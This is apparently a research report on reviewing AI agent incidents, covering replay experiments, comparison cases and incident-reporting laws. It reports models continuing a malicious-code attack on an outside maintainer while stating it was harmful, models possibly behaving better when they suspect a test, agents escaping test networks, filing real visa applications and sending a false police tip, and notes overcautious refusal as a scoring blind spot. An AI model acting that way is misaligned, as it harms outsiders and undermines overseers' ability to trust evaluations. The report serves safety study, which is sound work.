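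These replays began when harmful behaviour was already under way, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may partly have been continuing the behaviour it saw in the record. The replays don't show how well a reminder would work at the start of a task, before the agent has committed to a course of action.

### AISI's edited summaries

In October 2026 Järviniemi and colleagues published replays of the most serious run in AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from when the model was about to submit the code, edited it, and resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

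They wrote 16 edits that stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, 25 with four, and so on up to 16. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

When questioned after about four clarifying edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued attacking in all 25 replays that included all 16 edits. If Järviniemi and colleagues had only questioned the model, they might have concluded that four edits were enough to stop the attack.

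They then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited the attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), so the prohibition lowered the rate by 88 percentage points. With so few replays, the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The estimate also applies only to a summary that already contained the other 16 edits.

The model's own summary had called the people involved "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording with neutral terms in every replay, so even the version with no other edits differed from the original. The attacks continued, so the misleading wording wasn't necessary to sustain them. Estimating how much it contributed would require replays with the original summary.

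Other models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same 225 replays on ten models, and the models continued the attack in 42% of all replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. This result depends somewhat on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when asked whether the maintainer was real.

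### A hundred scenarios, eight models

Replays of a single run can't show how often a model would misbehave in other situations, so Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models the same 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers mainly measured whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

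| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
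| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the gaps between models can't come from differences in their tasks, as they might have in the original 122 runs. Mythos 5 attacked about 8.6 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in these scenarios. In the original evaluation, it took unsanctioned action about 7.3 times as often, but that figure uses a broader outcome and rests on a single GPT-5.6 Sol run.

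The two zeros may have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reported that something prevented it from attacking. GPT-5.5 might attack if it were more capable or the target were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the transcript length limit before finishing.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested only hacking challenges and don't claim that the rates apply to other work. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they had little information about how the companies trained the models.

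### When a model suspects a test

Investigators can't repeat a dangerous run on the real internet, so they have to simulate it, and the model may detect the simulation. If it treats its surroundings as fake, it may attack more freely than it would in real use, which would make the measured rate too high. The rate could also be too low, because the model may hold back if it treats the run as a test of its behaviour.

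In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident replays. They kept it in the 100-scenario test but warned that its 32% result is hard to interpret.

The opposite problem affects the newer Claude models. They attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, since the newer models may simply be better at recognising a test.

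To explain the whole drop in the attack rate from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs, assuming it never attacks when it suspects one and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. However, a model can suspect a test without writing it down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment, though the question may have prompted some of these mentions.

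Anthropic has some evidence for the other explanation, since adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the size of the improvement in behaviour depends on who measures it. In Anthropic's own simulated challenge, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

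Investigators could also vary Opus 5's suspicion that it is being tested. In half of the replays, they could insert a remark that the session looks like a test, and in the other half, a neutral remark of the same length. If Opus 5 attacked equally rarely in both halves, suspicion would be a less likely explanation for its low attack rate.

### Repairs that would have happened anyway

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with no help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) allows for this when measuring how well AI models diagnose other models' failures. Its agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue from there five times.

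It then runs a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same procedure, also five times.

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven of the diagnosing models proposed a corrected email, and with it the agent succeeded in all five continuations. With the original email it succeeded in one of five, so the repair scored 80 points instead of 100. Another model changed the amount of an earlier refund. The agent then failed all five continuations, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund. That repair scored −60, which shows that it made things worse, while a success rate of zero alone would show only that it didn't help.

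Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was 32.3. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between models was statistically significant. When they replayed failures from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

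The placebo also corrects for where a model chooses to step in. Agents succeeded after 49.7% of GPT-6 Astra's repairs and 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but both models scored 42.9 on causal repair. GPT-6 Astra had picked steps from which the agents were more likely to recover anyway.

A successful repair doesn't have to address the original cause. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could fix the run. A reviewer who wants to prevent the next failure would still need to know why the agent didn't read the policy.

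### Does the replay match the original?

A replay is informative only if the restored system behaves like the original. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action before each intervention and check that every result matches the original, which is easy in their simulated shop. The AISI and Anthropic replays restored the model's text and simulated the rest of the world, so an exact match was impossible.

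In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show that checking whether replays agree with one another can fail to reveal that they are wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored five copies of each. They used a fixed program in place of the AI model. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

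The saved states left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies started from the same wrong position. Restoring the right one removed every difference. The final score was the same in all the runs, so a researcher who checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed the error.

Running more replays doesn't solve this. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging can reduce random noise but generally can't remove a shift in one direction. If a simulator always makes outsiders slow to reply, for example, a thousand replays will all have that flaw.

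Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for researchers who claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. These researchers should test the claim by changing that history in a replay, or use a method that others have validated this way. They should also publish a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original. Some questions require exact agreement, while others require only that the outcomes occur equally often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such rate reported for any of the replay methods they examined. Shah's method comes closest because it includes a measure of how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah's paper gives no figure for it.

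### The missing arm

The incident replays all begin with a run that went wrong, and they can show what would have stopped that run without using uneventful runs for comparison. But an organisation that adopts the change will apply it to all its runs, most of which would have ended well without it. The experiments don't include the same change made in uneventful runs and near misses, matched to the harmful runs by model, task and length.

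Some of those uneventful runs ended well by luck. Here is an invented set of 1,000 runs, 10 of which did harm.

| | Replays of the 10 harmful runs | Replays of the 990 uneventful runs | Harms expected in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% do harm | 0.6% do harm | 10 |
| Changed | 20% do harm | 1.2% do harm | 14 |

Investigators who replayed only the harmful runs would think the change halves the risk, when it raises the total by 40%. This could happen if the change were a warning that described the forbidden route in detail and so gave the idea to agents that hadn't considered it. Investigators would need about 3,900 changed and 3,900 unchanged replays to reliably detect a rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, which is about four of each per uneventful run. They would need more if replays of the same run tend to end the same way.

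More often, a change will have side effects on ordinary work. The research model in Anthropic's incident went looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down. In one set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding the target down. This is a promising safeguard, but the task in that run had become impossible. If the same offer led agents to abandon 2% of solvable tasks, they would abandon 2,000 in every 100,000, compared with 10 at a rate of 0.01%. Anthropic could only tell which rate was closer to the truth by replaying runs with a working target.

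The 100 scenarios have a similar gap. A model that refused all contact with outside programmers would score 0%, the best possible result, even though reporting bugs to them is normal work. To detect this overcaution, AISI would need matching scenarios in which contacting an outsider is part of the job.

A second experiment by Canale and Soulis supplies part of the missing arm. A supervising model watches a run and can replace one action before it takes effect, without being shown how the run ends. Each of five supervisors saw the 62 failures mixed with 25 successes, and stepped in on at least 59 of the failures and between 1 and 8 of the successes. These false alarms did no measurable damage, because the agents still finished their tasks.

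Failures will usually be a much smaller share of runs in practice than in this test. The supervisor with the best overall score stepped in on 59 of the 62 failures and 2 of the 25 successes. If 1% of runs were heading for failure, only about one in nine of its interventions would be needed.

The successes weren't well matched to the failures either. One agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced 18 of the 25 successes and none of the failures, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent instead of the mistake. Canale and Soulis gave four of the supervisors six more successes from the other agents and found no sign that this had happened. They also kept only successes that recurred in at least 80% of replays. This makes the scores more stable but removes the runs that ended well by luck, which are the most like near misses.

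Reviewers of a near miss usually have to guess what would have happened otherwise, but replays could settle the question. If a safeguard blocked an agent's command, investigators could remove the safeguard in simulation and see how often harm follows. They could also check whether a proposed change would weaken whatever had stopped the harm. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the research model never stopped. A privacy filter that hides company names from agents might therefore remove one of the few cues that lead such a model to stop, and replays of ordinary runs might never reveal this effect.

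Uneventful runs would also test the simulator. If agents often attack outsiders in unchanged replays of these runs, the simulation may be making attacks more likely, in which case the attack rates from the incident replays would also be too high.

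## Adding comparison cases to an incident review

A company that has just had an incident can add comparison cases from its own logs. It needs a list of its runs and a few days of someone's reading time. Here is an invented example.

A software company's AI agent clears old files out of business customers' storage. One customer tells the agent to leave a folder of signed contracts alone, and several hours later the agent deletes it. The log shows that the session had grown too long, so the software had replaced the early part with a summary that left out the customer's instruction. The reviewers don't yet know how often summaries drop instructions in runs that end well, but an ordinary review would probably stop here and recommend that summaries always carry over such instructions.

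### Before anyone reads the comparison logs

The reviewers first write down their question: is the agent more likely to delete something it was told to keep if the instruction has dropped out of the text it can see? They choose one factor in advance because a long log contains dozens of things that could look like a cause. If they tested ten irrelevant factors, each with a 1% chance of looking important by luck, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would look important. They can still examine other factors, but should report them as leads for a later review.

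The reviewers then look for more cases, since one is rarely enough. Even if the harmful run had lost its instruction and none of 20 comparison runs had, chance alone would produce that result one time in 21. The company checks the quarter's deletion records against customers' instructions and finds three more wrongful deletions, two of which the customers hadn't noticed. Across the four runs, the earliest wrongful deletion was the agent's 58th action, so the reviewers decide to judge every run as it stood at its 50th action.

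The source population is therefore every run that could have become a case. In each one, the customer had told the agent to keep something, the agent had permission to delete files, and the run reached 50 actions without a wrongful deletion. Of the company's 200,000 runs that quarter, 6,000 qualify. This excludes short jobs, which would be easier to read but can't lose an instruction through summarising, because the software never summarises them. Including them would understate how often comparable harmless runs lose instructions.

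The company wants to know the overall risk, so the comparison group is all 5,996 other runs, including near misses in which a permission error stopped the deletion. The earlier table lists comparison groups for other questions. Someone outside the team that built the agent numbers these 5,996 runs, and a random-number generator picks 20. If a log is damaged, the reviewers take the next run on the random list and report the replacement. Without this rule, they might skip logs that are tedious to read, and long, messy logs are the most likely to contain a summary.

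Finally, the company cuts all 24 logs at the 50th action and shuffles them. Two readers who don't know which runs ended badly separately judge whether the agent could still see the instruction. They need a written rule for unclear cases, such as a summary that turns "leave the signed contracts alone" into "be careful with legal files". They also record how often they disagreed before resolving their disagreements.

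### What four cases can show

Suppose the instruction was missing in all 4 harmful runs and in 5 of the 20 comparison runs, or 9 of the 24 altogether. If losing the instruction made no difference, those 9 would be scattered at random among the 24. The chance that they would include all 4 harmful runs is the number of ways to choose 4 runs from 9, divided by the number of ways to choose 4 from 24:

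126 / 10,626 ≈ 0.012

This is a one-sided exact probability, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong in the expected direction. If the instruction had been missing in 15 of the comparison runs instead of 5, the probability would be 3,876 / 10,626, or about 0.36. Someone reviewing only the failures would find in both cases that all four runs had lost the instruction.

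Reading more comparison logs would help only a little. With 100 comparison runs instead of 20, and the same share of them with lost instructions, the probability of 0.012 would fall to 0.005 and the probability of 0.36 to 0.33. If three quarters of harmless runs have lost instructions, the probability can't fall below about 0.32 however many logs are read, because four harmful runs would all have lost instructions by chance that often.

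Even the stronger result is consistent with either a modest or a very large effect. None of the harmful runs kept the instruction, so the odds ratio is infinite, and its 95% confidence interval starts at about 1.4.

The company can estimate the absolute risk because it knows how many runs it sampled from. If a quarter of the 5,996 harmless runs lost the instruction, that is about 1,500 runs, so roughly one in 375 runs with a lost instruction ended in a wrongful deletion. If three quarters did, the risk is about one in 1,125.

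The reviewers should then check how easily the result of 0.012 could change.

| What might be wrong | Probability after the change |
|---|---|
| One of the harmful runs had actually kept the instruction | 0.09 |
| The company missed a fifth deletion, in a run that kept the instruction | 0.04 |
| Two of the deletions were really one event, such as one customer's faulty template used twice | 0.03 |
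| All four deletions were really one event | 0.29 |

The analysis also depends on how the reviewers draw the sample. If they had matched each harmful run with five comparison runs, say from the same week, they would have to compare runs within each group of six. If the five lost instructions were spread as evenly as possible across the groups, the probability would be about 0.019.

Confounding is harder to check. Customers with complicated storage may have both longer sessions, which lose more instructions, and more files that are easy to delete by mistake. Four cases are too few to analyze complicated and simple jobs separately, so the reviewers should say that they can't rule out this explanation.

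The reviewers can report that wrongful deletions were associated with lost instructions in this version of the agent, but they can't conclude that carrying the instructions over would have prevented all four deletions, or that the next version will behave the same way. Replaying both harmful and uneventful runs with the instructions restored would be a better test of the fix.

### What current rules require

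The company in the example could search its own logs, but outside reviewers depend on what companies report and keep. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European and Californian definitions and deadlines. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) covers the New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
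| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", as above | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |

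According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to report incidents with these systems will probably have little practical effect before those dates. A European Commission page on draft guidance for the reporting duty gives August 2026, but it predates the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act.

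These definitions exclude most near misses. California's deception clause can cover an event before any harm occurs, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. GovAI notes that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the EU rules required a report, and they add that no such breakout has clearly met the American states' threshold.

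The state laws also lack requirements that would support a comparison. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

Federal guidance goes further but is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a list of ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of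 such an incident. An agent's escape from a test network that harms nobody is therefore an incident under the guidance but a near miss as this report uses the term. Anyone combining reports that follow the guidance with harm-based databases would have to reclassify those reports.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what the agencies want companies to do after an incident, including preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes. Companies can also share reports of incidents and near misses with the agencies. Hoefer expects these reports together to show which safeguards catch failures and to help insurers judge which ones reduce risk.

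The reports could support the first of these, but the second also requires harmless runs. In one of Hoefer's examples, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the practice copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. A full report would explain how this happened. To judge whether clearer instructions would help, a reviewer would also need runs in which the practice form failed to load and the model stopped.

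GovAI's September 2026 proposals would fill some of the other gaps. They include mandatory reporting of near misses, coverage of incidents during training and internal use, independent investigation of sufficiently serious events, and rules specifying which data developers must preserve.

None of these reporting rules or proposals requires records of comparable uneventful use. The closest existing requirement is in Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, which are separate from incident reporting. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Those logs would include uneventful use, but the articles don't require anyone to compare it with incidents. Regulators could get much of the information needed for a comparison by requiring companies that report an incident to preserve a random sample of similar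 runs from the same period and state how many runs the sample was drawn from.

NIST may yet address part of this. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work.

### Urgent fixes cannot wait

Companies often have to fix a fault within hours, and they should. The company in the example could start repeating customers' instructions in every summary on the day of the first deletion, because the fix takes little work and the mechanism is fairly clear. California's regulator likewise took Waymo's cars off the freeways without knowing how often they entered construction closures.

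Lawmakers face a similar problem, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. A company can more easily adopt an urgent fix before the comparison is ready and reconsider it later. It should copy the old logs first and record when each customer receives the fix, or it will confuse runs from before and after. It should still finish the comparison, which can help it decide whether to keep the fix, extend it to other products or look for another cause.

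### Catastrophes may have no precedent

One valid objection is that comparison studies need at least one case, and the worst AI accidents may not have happened yet. After 6,000 runs without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000 runs, which would be intolerable for an event that could kill thousands of people.

Reviewers can study precursors, which are less serious events that might lead to a catastrophe. Analysts did this with the space shuttle's O-rings, but part of their risk estimate still rested on engineering judgement. Precursors are also useful only if they would occur on the way to the catastrophe. Studying agents that break out of test networks would teach reviewers little about a model that gives subtly bad advice to a government for months. Developers have to rely on theory, testing and caution for dangers like that.

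### Deployments differ too much to match

A company may run one agent thousands of times on similar tasks, and those runs are often more alike than the patients in a medical study. Differences between the runs matter only if they cause confounding. Reviewers rarely need to compare systems as different as a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's coding agent, which have so little in common that comparing them would be pointless.

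The objection that deployments differ too much to compare counts at least as much against learning from failures alone. If they do differ that much, reviewers have little reason to think that a lesson from one incident applies to other deployments. Anyone who recommends a practice to a whole industry already assumes that its deployments are similar in the ways that matter.

The objection holds for one-off systems, such as an algorithm that only one court uses. Reviewers could compare such a system with itself at different times if the factor was present at some times and absent at others. Otherwise, they should rely on evidence of how the factor affected the outcome and avoid general claims about what prevents harm.

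### Companies hold the data and may choose flattering cases

A company could change the result of the earlier calculation by choosing the comparison runs itself. Suppose instructions were lost in 5 of 20 randomly sampled runs, which gives a probability of 0.012. A company that didn't want to pay for better summaries could instead pick 15 harmless runs with lost instructions and 5 without. Every log would be genuine, but the probability would rise to 0.36, and lost instructions would no longer seem to be a problem.

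An independent investigator can prevent this by drawing the sample from a complete list of runs and checking the list against billing or computing records. Anthropic's agreement to share transcripts with METR shows some access is possible. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the October guidance also encourages companies to work with "independent, external auditors". But a company can refuse, and it may have good reason to, because a random sample of supposedly uneventful runs could reveal incidents it didn't know about. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026.

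Legal risk makes companies even less willing to report candidly. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems are rarely meant to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People won't volunteer information to an agency that might fine them for it. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. For AI incidents, GovAI proposes testing legal protection for early, candid reports. This protection should also cover comparison runs.

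Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and call for strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also raise the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model often can't observe incidents, so it may have no logs to share. The objection therefore applies to most outside reviews until investigators have a right to draw their own samples. It is weaker for a company's internal review, but staff may still prefer comparisons that make their own work look good.

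### Logging costs money and threatens privacy

AI companies already have more logs than people can read. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in testing environments because of the volume of data. Comparison cases add little reading, since the example needed only 24 logs.

Storage is a larger problem because companies may discover harm late. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that Anthropic didn't detect until late September. A company that deleted ordinary logs after 30 days would have had no comparison runs left from July.

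Keeping a random sample of ordinary logs for longer would cost much less than keeping all of them. A 1% sample of 200,000 runs is 2,000 logs, but only about 60 of those would come from the 6,000 runs that qualified in the example, and perhaps none from a rarer task. The company should keep logs from a larger share of runs with dangerous permissions, and record what share of each type it kept so that analysts can correct for the uneven sampling. This plan would mostly answer the objection about cost.

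Privacy is harder to protect, because the comparison logs belong to people who had no incident and may not expect anyone to read their conversations. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Companies can reduce the risk by removing everything the readers don't need, or by letting investigators work inside the company's systems without copying the logs. They could also start with test runs, which often contain no customer data. Privacy remains a serious concern for conversations about health or self-harm, and a reviewer may have to accept a less precise comparison, such as one based on counts that the company calculates without releasing transcripts.
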